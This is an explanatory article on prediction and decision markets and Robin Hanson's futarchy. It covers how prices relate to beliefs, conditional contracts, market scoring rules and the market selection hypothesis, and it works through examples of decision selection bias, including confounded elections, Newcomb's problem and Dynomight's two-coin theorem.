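# Futarchy and market selection: whether markets choose well and reward accurate beliefs and good utilities

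## What are prediction markets, decision markets and market selection?

A prediction market trades contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins an election and nothing when she loses, its price is an estimate of her chance of winning. In a decision market, people bet on what will follow each possible action, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose among them. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea on 25 April 1996. In Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), he says it combines two older ideas: that speculative markets gather information well, and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular decision. Futarchy is his name for the use of decision markets in government, where a vote sets the measure of welfare and the markets determine the policies.

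Market selection is an older, separate subject. People who bet badly lose money and so have less to bet with afterwards. The market selection hypothesis is that this process drives out inaccurate traders until accurate ones hold the wealth and set the prices. Economists have also asked whether the process favours particular tastes.

### Reading a price as a probability

A contract that pays $1 if a bill becomes law this year might trade at $0.30. Someone who thinks the bill has a 40% chance expects the contract to pay $0.40 on average, so she expects to gain $0.10 on each one she buys. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain $0.10 on each one he sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. This is why the price is usually read as a forecast. In the simplest form of this convention, given in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer,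 2021), a price of $0.30 means a forecast of 30%.

Exactly where the price lies among the traders' beliefs depends on how much each of them buys or sells, and hence on how they feel about risk. Decision theory describes a person by a belief, meaning the probabilities she assigns to the possible outcomes, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she values it. Her expected utility from a bet is the average of those numbers weighted by her probabilities, and the theory assumes that she picks the bet with the highest expected utility. With logarithmic utility, the number is the logarithm of her wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Such a person dislikes risk. If she has $100, she would decline to bet $50 on a fair coin toss, because an equal chance of ending up with $150 or $50 has the same expected utility as having $86.60 for certain.

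Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out the price in a market of logarithmic traders. A trader with wealth y and belief q, facing a price π, buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, and a negative x means a sale. Setting total purchases equal to total sales gives a price equal to the mean belief, with each belief weighted by the wealth behind it. Suppose Ann has $300 and believes 0.6, while Ben has $100 and believes 0.2. The weighted mean is (300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.5. At that price Ann wants to buy 120 contracts and Ben wants to sell 120, so the market clears.

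Strictly, then, the price describes the traders, and it forecasts the event well only if the errors in their beliefs roughly cancel, as they would if each trader had seen independent but noisy evidence. Prediction markets have a good record on elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

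### What pulls price and probability apart

When traders' utility isn't logarithmic, the price can differ from their mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the gap for several utility functions. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the gap was typically no more than one point, and it grew as beliefs spread further. Traders who are less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility move the price towards $0.50, while more risk-averse traders move it towards $0 or $1.

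The largest gaps between the price and traders' mean belief come from a case raised by the economist Charles Manski, in which traders ignore risk and stake everything they own. At a price of $0.33, a buyer can trade twice as many contracts as an equally rich seller, who must put up $0.67 for each one, so the market clears only with two sellers for every buyer. From the price, we can infer only that about two-thirds of the traders hold beliefs below 0.33. Their mean belief could lie anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.56.

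Few people bet their whole fortune on one contract, and field evidence gives more support to the usual reading of a price as traders' mean belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at $0.55, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for distributions of belief that fitted both numbers, and the mean belief came out near 0.55 under every utility function they tried. They acknowledge that this is an easy test, because the gap between price and mean belief is small anyway when prices are near $0.50.

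Thin trading is a more practical problem. When few people trade, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is wide, and the last price may be out of date. People also have a reason not to leave offers open, since only someone better informed might accept them.

Prices also depend on how long traders must leave their money in a contract before it settles. Maresca gives the example of a contract at $0.50 which a trader believes to be worth $0.60. The trader expects to make ten cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same capital in a diversified portfolio might earn 50% or more. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor that falls with the time to settlement. They illustrate this with a Polymarket question, "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", on which the "No"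 side traded for months at around $0.96. A buyer of $1,000 of "No" would earn about 4.2% for leaving the money there most of the year, so the gap between $0.96 and $1 looks more like interest than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. People placed some $3.3 million on the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

The discount also depends on what else traders could do with the cash. According to the essay *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, in June 2024 Polymarket still gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, rather than a realistic figure nearer 1%, because traders preferred to keep money free for other bets.

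The general size of the effect is still disputed. Gebele and Matthes found that prices of near-certain contracts on Polymarket fell further below the observed frequencies the longer the wait for settlement, and that correcting for their estimated discount removed roughly 48 to 88% of this pattern. However, some of these contracts may still have been uncertain, which would inflate the estimate. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders, holding their information constant, and found that lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in an earlier analysis of real trades. Simulated traders may be more orderly than people, so this is weak evidence that the bias on real exchanges is small. The longer horizon had a much larger effect on participation in the simulations, which fell from 75% of the traders'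 wealth to 17%. Interest on open positions raised it back to 62%. Kalshi has paid such interest since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025.

### The conditional contract

A decision-maker needs to know what will happen if she acts. A conditional contract is a bet that the exchange cancels and refunds unless a stated condition is met. Hanson's *Policy Markets* gives the example of bets on war that are called off if Bill Clinton is not re-elected. The price of these bets estimates the probability of war if he is re-elected.

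Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment is below 5% in two years, on condition that the central bank raises interest rates next month. A trader buys 100 of these contracts at $0.40 each and pays $40.

| What happens | She receives | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rates rise, unemployment is below 5% | $100 | +$60 |
| Rates rise, unemployment is 5% or more | $0 | −$40 |
| Rates do not rise | $40 (refund) | $0 |

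Let r be her probability that rates rise, and q her probability of low unemployment given that they do. Her expected gain per contract is r(q − 0.40), which is positive when q is above 0.40 and negative when q is below it, whatever the value of r. The price therefore estimates the conditional probability q.

Her expected gain still depends on the probability of a rise. If q is 0.50, the 100 contracts bring her an expected $10 when a rise is certain and $2.50 when it has one chance in four, for the same outlay. Traders therefore have little reason to study an action that almost nobody expects, and its market is likely to be thin.

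Hanson also showed how to get the same bet without any refunds. The exchange splits each dollar into assets that pay $1 in one situation only. Suppose they trade at these prices:

- rates rise and unemployment is low: $0.10
- rates rise and unemployment is not low: $0.15
- rates do not rise and unemployment is low: $0.45
- rates do not rise and unemployment is not low: $0.30

The first two assets together pay $1 whenever rates rise, and cost $0.25. The conditional probability of low unemployment given a rise is therefore 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. Our trader turns her $40 into 40 assets that pay if rates rise and 40 that pay if they do not. She keeps the second 40 and swaps the first 40 for 100 assets that pay if rates rise and unemployment is low. If rates do not rise, she gets her $40 back and the bet is cancelled.

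The same prices give the probability of low unemployment without a rise, 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. A decision market has one such conditional contract for each available action and a rule for choosing an action based on the prices. Here the probability of low unemployment is 0.40 with a rise and 0.60 without one, so a central bank that cared only about unemployment would not raise rates. Delayed settlement matters less for this comparison than for a single price, because if both contracts settle on the same date, the same discount multiplies both prices and leaves their order unchanged. A harder problem is that the difference of 0.20 may not measure what a rise would do to unemployment, since central banks tend to raise rates in particular circumstances.

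### Paying for a forecast

An ordinary market needs at least two people willing to bet on the same question. Conditional questions make this harder because, as Hanson points out in *Conditional Markets*, N events yield about N² pairs of one event given another. The alternative is to pay people directly for forecasts, but the payment rule must encourage honest reports. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability r receives r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she can expect $0.58 from reporting it honestly but $0.70 from reporting 1, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

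A proper scoring rule is a payment rule that maximizes a forecaster's expected payment when she reports what she believes. The logarithmic score pays b log r, where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and b is a fixed sum of money. This score is never positive, but the sponsor can add a constant without changing the incentives. If b is $100, her belief is again 0.7 and the logarithm is natural, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −$61.09, while reporting 0.5 gives −$69.31 and 0.9 gives −$76.45. In general, if she believes p and reports r, her expected score is b[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)], which is highest when r = p.

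Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned this into a market. The market has one current forecast, which anyone may change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, Ann moves it to 0.6, Ben moves it to 0.8, and the event happens. Ann gets 100 log(0.6/0.5) = $18.23 and Ben gets 100 log(0.8/0.6) = $28.77. The total is $47.00, the same amount the sponsor would have paid one person for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. Intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 log 2, or $69.31.

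An automated market maker can produce the same payments without showing traders any logarithms. This is a program that always quotes a price, sells contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, and raises the price as it sells. To move the price from $0.50 to $0.60, Ann buys 40.55 contracts for $22.31. If the event happens, she collects $40.55, a profit of $18.23 (after rounding), and otherwise she loses the $22.31. She can trade without a partner, which solves the thin-market problem but requires a bounded subsidy. The logarithmic version has another advantage for conditional questions. Hanson proved that a bet on unemployment given a rate rise doesn't change the estimated chance of the rise. His guarantee of honesty assumes that traders maximise expected money. A cautious trader would stop before the price reached her true belief.

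How much is a correction worth? The answer is a quantity that runs through the theory of market selection as well. Relative entropy, D(p‖q), is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by believing q when p is true:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and D is zero only when the belief is exactly right. If the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the belief is 0.5, then D = 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532, or about 0.082 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A trader who knows that the chance is 0.7 and finds the forecast at 0.5 expects to earn b times D by correcting it, which is $8.23 when b is $100. Over 100 independent repetitions, the loss adds up to 8.2 nats, and the evidence then typically favours the true probability over the mistaken one by odds of about 3,700 to 1.

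### Incentive and selection

One question about a market is whether it chooses well today. This depends on whether, under the market's payment rule, each trader expects to earn the most by moving the price towards her own estimate, given her current beliefs. The logarithmic score meets this condition in a prediction market with a single trader and a single round. It may fail in a decision market, where the prices determine which contracts the exchange will cancel.

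The other question is how repeated trading changes the distribution of wealth, and through it the prices. In the earlier example, Ann, with $300 and a belief of 0.6, and Ben, with $100 and a belief of 0.2, traded 120 contracts at $0.50. If the event happens, Ann has $360 and Ben has $40, and the price of the next contract of the same kind, which is the wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs, is $0.56. If the event doesn't happen, the next price is $0.44. The price changes because wealth has passed from one trader to the other, even though their beliefs are the same as before. Logarithmic traders like these stake their wealth in the pattern known as Kelly betting. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish this shift of wealth from two other ways in which a market can come to predict well, by averaging beliefs that differ and by letting traders learn from prices what others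 know.

The idea that markets select goes back to Alchian (1950). In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, he argued that "maximise profit" is no guide to action under uncertainty, because nobody can know which action will bring the highest profit. Economists can still predict which firms will last, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners intended. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route.

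Alchian cautioned that survival proves little, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors and may do so by luck. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. We therefore can't infer much from a long record of success unless we know how many started.

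In 1953 Milton Friedman used market selection to defend economists' common assumption that firms maximise their expected returns, even though managers do not solve the equations. He argued that a firm whose conduct happens to match the maximising one prospers and gains resources to expand, even if habit or chance guides its manager, while other firms lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat the surviving firms as if they maximised.

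Applied to traders, the argument is called the market selection hypothesis. People often credit it to Friedman, but Blume and Easley think this is a mistake and point to Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner, who worked out its implications for asset markets in the mid-1960s. Blume and Easley's model describes a trader by a belief, a utility function and a discount factor, which is the weight she gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. The discount factor complicates the hypothesis, because a patient trader who saves her winnings can become wealthier than a better forecaster who spends hers.

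## How does futarchy turn prices into decisions?

Hanson (2000) gives the fullest account of futarchy's rules in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which he revised several times before a journal published it in 2013. His basic rule is that a proposal becomes law when a market clearly estimates that national welfare would be higher with it than without it.

### The welfare measure

The bets are settled on a number Hanson calls GDP+, because he expects it to start from gross domestic product and improve on it. Elected representatives define it by passing bills, and independent agencies calculate it afterwards. His simplest version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, discounting later years by a few per cent annually. Another version adds the square roots of each social group's GDP, which makes the measure sensitive to inequality. Suppose two groups each produce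 100, so the score is 10 + 10 = 20. A policy that took one group to 196 and the other to 16 would raise total output from 200 to 212 but lower the score to 14 + 4 = 18, so it would fail.

Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness to the welfare measure, and could give some weight to foreigners and animals. They could even include things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of city centres. For that, Hanson suggests asking several independent commissions to rank cities around the world and taking the median. Paying teachers by a noisy measure works badly, because they dislike the risk and may neglect whatever isn't measured. Hanson thinks speculators don't have this problem, since they only forecast the number.

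Some of the rules protect the welfare measure. Several agencies could collect the same data, with the median as the official figure. Markets are not allowed to approve a policy that substantially changes how the agencies measure welfare, since speculators would favour a policy that merely inflated the statistics. Courts could strike down a definition of welfare that favours a specific policy, such as one that adds a large bonus to the welfare score if the government builds a particular road.

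Omissions from the welfare measure are harder to guard against. Buterin (2014) points out in *An Introduction to Futarchy* that if the measure were GDP per capita, a policy of killing everyone except the super-rich would win. Hanson's safeguard is a second market that forecasts welfare as representatives will define it in, say, a year's time. A proposal fails if prices in that market clearly indicate that it would do harm. This helps only if representatives would notice the omission and correct it, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

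### One proposal from start to finish

Anyone may propose a policy by paying a fee, $100,000 in Hanson's illustrative rules. The proposer must name a short period in which the markets can approve the policy, and say what people must do to comply and which earlier laws it replaces. Traders in one market then estimate GDP+ if the proposal passes, and traders in another estimate it if current policy continues. The proposal passes only if the first market's price exceeds the second's by at least twice the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell) in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Traders bet with shares in an index fund or with inflation-indexed bonds, so they earn an ordinary return while they wait, which should reduce the discount that long delays put on prices.

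Suppose someone proposes replacing the tax on house purchases with an annual tax on land. To keep the example simple, GDP+ covers the next ten years and lies between 0 and 1. Each contract pays that fraction of one fund share. Carla has studied land taxes and expects GDP+ to be 0.560 if the proposal passes. She buys 1,000 contracts in the adoption market from Dev at 0.530 each, for 530 fund shares. Erik is optimistic about the economy under the existing tax and buys 500 contracts in the other market at 0.518 each, for 259 fund shares. As more traders look into land taxes, the adoption price rises.

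| | Price if adopted (spread) | Price if not adopted (spread) | Lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.515 | 0.520 | −0.005 | |
| First week's average | 0.538 (0.005) | 0.521 (0.004) | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Second week's average | 0.541 (0.004) | 0.520 (0.004) | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The veto market shows no clear harm, so the land tax becomes law. The proposer receives $1 million, ten times the fee. The exchange cancels every trade in the other market, so Erik gets his 259 fund shares back and makes neither a profit nor a loss, however good his forecast was.

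Ten years later, the agencies announce that GDP+ was 0.550. Carla's contracts pay 550 fund shares, a profit of 20. Dev had split each of 1,000 fund shares into one contract that pays GDP+ and another that pays the remainder. He sold the first kind to Carla for 530 shares and the second kind pays him 450, so he ends up with 980 and loses 20. Carla could have taken a smaller profit by selling her contracts for about 541 shares when the tax became law.

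Nobody observes what GDP+ would have been under the old tax. The contracts settle on GDP+, not on the tax's effect, so Carla would have lost money in a deep recession even if the land tax had made it milder. The price lead of 0.021 is a good reason to adopt the tax only if traders forecast well in both markets and the lead reflects the tax's causal effect. Prices can mislead when the decision depends on information that arrives after traders have set them. Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, and he would avoid it by fixing the decision time in advance and having the prices determine the decision.

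A rich opponent of land taxes could try to block them by selling contracts in the adoption market until the price fell, but this would offer other traders a bargain. Hanson argues that they would push the price back up, and that the prospect of trading against her would attract people to study the policy. Averaging prices over two weeks gives them time to respond. The argument assumes that the other traders have enough money between them and can judge roughly how much of her selling is meant to influence the decision. If they think she may know something, they will let the price move.

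Futarchy also needs a way to limit which proposals are considered. If there are too many, a bad one could pass because nobody had time to examine it. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests auctioning a proposal slot each day or week and paying successful proposers perhaps a third of the market's estimate of their proposal's value. He also notes that a good proposal can fail because everyone expects it to pass soon anyway, which makes the prices conditional on adoption and rejection nearly equal. His solution is to propose first that, if the policy fails in the next round, the government will not adopt it for a long time. The prices then reflect the loss from rejecting it.

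Many decisions are too small to affect national welfare detectably. Market prices could not show whether one stadium would raise GDP+, but they might show whether a general law on stadiums would. Such a law could approve any stadium that market prices indicate would raise a measure of regional welfare. Similarly, speculators could use a slow, cautious basic rule, such as one that requires a price lead to last a year, to approve a faster rule that requires only a week.

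### The argument for it

Hanson's argument runs as follows:

1. Democracies adopt bad policies largely because they fail to use information that somebody has or could get.
2. Speculative markets are the best general institutions we know for gathering information.
3. People can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well, even when they could not agree beforehand on which policies would help.
4. Markets can therefore bet on how well the nation will do under each policy, and governments should adopt the policies that the prices clearly favour.

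Hanson cites surveys as evidence for the claim about democracies, including the finding that only 29% of US adults could name their congressman. He also notes that policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice, and that governments often consult academics to justify decisions they have already made. He infers that such failures may do great harm, because growth differs widely between nations, including democracies. This inference is the weakest part of his case, since growth rates differ for many reasons and a government may knowingly choose a harmful policy that benefits a powerful group. Hanson accepts that there are other causes, but finds it hard to imagine governments choosing bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad.

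Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that experts put in charge might do what is good for themselves, and would soon cease to be the relevant experts. A market doesn't need anyone to identify the experts in advance, since people who overrate their own knowledge lose money and eventually stop betting.

There is better evidence that markets gather information well. According to Hanson, racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. He also cites a study of election markets to explain how biased people can produce an accurate price. The traders who posted offers for others to accept invested twice as much as the rest and made one-sixth as many errors. But he knew of no study that compared markets directly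 with academic-style institutions. Forecasting national welfare over decades, under a policy that nobody has tried, is also much harder than forecasting horse races or quarterly sales, which are over quickly and which traders see many times.

Whether people can measure national success afterwards depends partly on facts and partly on values. Hanson observes that people in Sweden are clearly more satisfied with their lives on average than people in Ethiopia, and that economists already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest they raise GDP. He argues that anyone who accepts such a recommendation should also accept a market estimate that a policy will raise GDP, since a persuasive study would persuade speculators too. This is a reasonable challenge to economists who already rely on GDP, but it is weaker against people who reject GDP as a goal. Buterin reports the objection that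 people may disagree about the measure as much as they now disagree about policies. Representatives would have to decide, for example, how much income a year of life is worth.

Most policies also have effects far smaller than the gap between Sweden and Ethiopia, and small effects are hard to bet on. In an example from Buterin, an analyst expects a company's shares to be worth $7.20 in a year if its chief executive stays, give or take $2.50, and thinks the executive adds $0.08 to the price. The conditional markets price the shares at $7.70 if he stays and $7.40 if he leaves, which implies he adds $0.30. She is sure this is too much, so she might sell in the first market and buy in the second. But he will probably stay, and then the exchange will cancel her purchase, leaving her with a large bet against the company. Buterin concludes that futarchy is likely to suit large decisions better than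 fine-grained ones.

Hanson does not claim to have shown that futarchy would work. He compares himself to an engineer, who will gladly pursue an idea with a 5% chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying. He would begin with laboratory experiments, then try futarchy in companies and government agencies before any nation adopted it.

### Weaker and narrower versions

Hanson and others have proposed versions that give the prices less power or apply them to a simpler goal.

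| Version | Who decides | What is the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices as advice | Officials, managers or voters | Whatever they choose; the prices only forecast the results |
| Veto over bills | The legislature, unless the market blocks a bill | The legislature's own aims, without lowering the official welfare measure |
| Central bank rule | The prices | A government formula combining growth, unemployment and inflation |
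| Dismissing a chief executive | The board, or the prices if the company's charter says so | The share price |
| Token-price futarchy | The prices | The price of the organisation's token |
| Predictocracy | The prices | Later approval of the decision |

Decision markets were originally meant to give advice. In *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) used the example of gun control. People would compare the market's probability of less crime with gun control and without it. He hoped that the public would learn to defer to such estimates and that politicians would then have to follow. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records a smaller application, in which an aid organisation funds the projects that would reduce mortality most according to market estimates.

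The market veto comes from the 2013 version of Hanson's paper. The legislature would pass bills much as it does now, but a bill could not become law if the market estimate of welfare was clearly lower with it than without it. For a central bank, Hanson would run three markets each week, conditional on raising interest rates, lowering them or leaving them unchanged. If the price for a rise stayed above the price for no change all week, the bank would raise rates.

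A company can use its share price as the measure, so it doesn't have to define welfare. Hanson's *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996) proposed a market in a company's shares where the exchange cancels all trades unless the chief executive leaves within a year. A price well above the ordinary share price would indicate that he should go. However, the ordinary price already includes the chance that he will leave. If the shares are worth D with a new chief executive and K with the present one, and p is the probability that he leaves, the ordinary price is about pD + (1 − p)K. The gap between the two market prices is then about (1 − p)(D − K). With D at $110, K at $100 and an 80% chance of departure, a real difference of $10 appears as a gap of only $2.

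His later version avoids this by comparing D with K directly. The company's charter would require the board to dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the dismissal market offered more than sellers asked in the other market. Employees could trade anonymously, but the chief executive would have to trade under his own name. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* reports that nobody ever built the market. FutureSearch tried AI forecasts instead, and the estimated differences between keeping and dismissing chief executives were consistently small relative to the uncertainty.

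Token-price futarchy applies the idea to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold and spend money through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A DAO can issue tokens that people trade much like shares. In the scheme Buterin described, the DAO creates a batch of new tokens each round, and anyone may propose who should receive them. For each proposal, the DAO distributes two assets. If the proposal wins, one converts into a fixed amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the other into a fixed number of the DAO's tokens. If it loses, both become worthless.

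The exchange rate between the two assets estimates what the DAO's token will be worth if the proposal wins. Suppose one unit of the first asset converts into 0.05 ether and one unit of the second into 0.1 tokens. If one unit of the second trades for 1.2 units of the first, 0.1 tokens are worth 0.06 ether, so the estimated token price is 0.6 ether. After about two weeks of trading, the DAO adopts the proposal with the highest average price. Under this highest-price rule, a proposal doesn't need a clear lead over the status quo to win. Anyone can still defend the status quo by proposing to send the new tokens to an address from which nobody can spend them.

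Buterin thought that futarchy would suit DAOs better than governments because their goal is simpler and a bad decision wastes only one round's tokens. Everyone who receives the paired assets also starts with a position in the market, which should increase participation.

Even a simple financial goal can reward the wrong proposals. Hanson imagines an organisation with $100 invested that seeks to maximise total investment. Someone offers to invest $1 more in return for 60% ownership. If nothing else changes, investment rises to $101 and the markets favour the offer, although the existing owners' stake falls from $100 to $40.40. A token-price goal would count that dilution as a loss, but *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes other ways for a proposer to push the token's price conditional on passing above its price conditional on failing without creating matching value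 for token holders. The paper suggests having reviewers screen proposals, but reviewers could then let their own harmful proposals through and block proposals from other people.

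## Do conditional prices show what a decision would cause?

A conditional price estimates the probability of an outcome given that an action takes place, written P(outcome | action). A decision-maker wants the probability of the outcome if she takes the action, which statisticians write P(outcome | do(action)). The two differ when the action tends to occur in circumstances that affect the outcome for other reasons. People with high levels of vitamin D, for example, are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little. Someone betting on whether a stranger will die, conditional on high vitamin D, should still use the 56% figure, even if she thinks the vitamin does nothing.

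The same gap can arise for policies. Let W(a) be the welfare that would follow if the government took action a. The contract on a settles only if the government does take it, so its price estimates the average of W(a) over those cases alone. Decision selection bias is the difference between that average and the one the government needs:

bias = E[W(a) | the government chooses a] − E[W(a)]

E is the expected value given the information already in the price. The bias is zero if traders would learn nothing more about W(a) from finding out that the government had chosen a.

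### Confounded elections and Newcomb's problem

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) imagined a US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters use a market to find out whether a Clinton victory would raise the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everybody knows that in each state the winner has no effect on whether North Korea attacks.

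| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

An attack occurs in two of the seven states, so its causal probability is 2/7 under either candidate. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so the price conditional on her victory is 1/3. For Bush it is 1/4. The prices differ because Kim's survival is a confounder, a common cause of the election result and the attack. Voters who followed the prices would elect Bush even though this would not make an attack less likely, and even though every trader is rational and fully informed.

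One remedy is to run separate markets for each value of the confounder and average their prices, weighted by the probability of each value. If Kim stays, the chance of an attack under Clinton is 1/2, and if he falls it is zero, so the causal probability is (1/2 × 4/7) + (0 × 3/7) = 2/7. This soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and the exchange would cancel nearly all of them. Traders may also disagree about what the confounders are. The other remedy is for voters to bind themselves to elect whichever candidate the prices favour. Kim's fate could then influence the election only through the prices. Anders_H thought this would work in theory, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

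In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld restated the objection in terms of decision theory, arguing that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

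Suppose a decision market makes the choice and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Traders expect $990,000 conditional on taking one box and $11,000 conditional on taking both, so the highest-price rule takes one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box always adds $1,000. Oesterheld (2018) proved in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent who repeats whatever has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. Markets would tend toward evidential decision theory too, since they pay traders for forecasting what follows the actions that people actually take.

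Whether one-boxing is a fault depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem, and governments rarely face predictors like the one in it. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, revived the objection in 2025 as a point about statistics. Dynomight argued that conditional prices, like observational data, are useful evidence, but that a correlation in them does not establish a cause.

### The two-coin market

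Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Given what the traders know, A is one percentage point more likely to land heads than B.

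Now suppose that somebody may find out what kind of coin B is before the close. If it always lands heads, its price rises and the organiser tosses it. If it always lands tails, its price probably falls and the organiser cancels the bets. Let c be the chance of cancellation if B is always-tails. A trader who pays x for a contract on B has an expected gain of

0.59(1 − x) − 0.41(1 − c)x

which is zero when

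x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

With no chance of cancellation, the contract on B is worth $0.59. It is worth $0.74 if c is 0.5 and $0.94 if c is 0.9, and it is worth more than a contract on A once c exceeds about 0.04. The bias arises because the trader gets her money back mainly when she would have lost it. If the organiser were equally likely to cancel the bets whichever kind of coin B was, the trader would still sometimes get a refund, but the break-even price would stay at $0.59.

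In 2025 Bolton Bailey ran this example as an actual market and, 24 hours before it closed, revealed what kind of coin B was. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as the formula predicts when they expect to learn this before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the wider argument that the market was part of, among forecasters on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

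Bailey's market shows that traders do take refunds into account, and that a decision-maker who read the prices early would have thought coin B was much better. It does not show that a decision market chooses badly, because the prices were right when the market closed. Dynomight acknowledged this in an account that Hanson quotes, explaining that by then everyone knew what kind of coin B was. Discussing a similar case, in which a scan reveals a coin's bias before prices are final, Dynomight granted that the bad incentive might disappear before the end, but pointed out that earlier prices would still be a poor way to share information.

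Dynomight then changed the example so that the wrong price could last until the decision. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what kind of coin B is. Otherwise nothing happens. The reveal therefore has an even chance of coming before the close, which makes c equal to 0.5 and B worth $0.74. If the markets close first, the organiser tosses B, which is the wrong coin.

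That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could easily be larger. If q is the probability that B is always-heads, the same reasoning gives B a price of 2q/(1 + q), which is above $0.60 whenever q is above 0.43. At q = 0.45, B would trade at $0.62, and the market would choose it over a coin that is 15 percentage points more likely to land heads.

### Dynomight's theorem

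Dynomight proved that no payment rule can correct this as long as a low closing price cancels the bets. Let x be what a trader pays, y the closing price and z the result. The payout can be any function f(x, y, z) that equals x when y is below a threshold. No such function always makes the trader bid what she believes the result to be worth.

The proof compares two beliefs that she might hold. For a coin, they could be these:

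| | First belief | Second belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price closes below the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads if it closes at or above the threshold | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of heads if it closes below the threshold | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of heads | 40% | 55% |

The two beliefs also agree on how likely each closing price above the threshold is, and on the chance of heads at each of those prices. They differ only about cases where she gets her money back however the coin would have landed. Each possible bid therefore has the same expected payout under both beliefs, so her best bid is also the same. One bid cannot be both $0.40 and $0.55, so under at least one of the beliefs she bids something other than the overall chance of heads.

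Dynomight's first version of the proof assumed only that the two beliefs agreed on the average result above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, noticed that this was too weak, because a payout that is not proportional to the result could still have a different expected value under each belief. The corrected proof requires the beliefs to agree on the whole joint distribution of price and result, and it also works when the threshold is random, such as the price of another coin.

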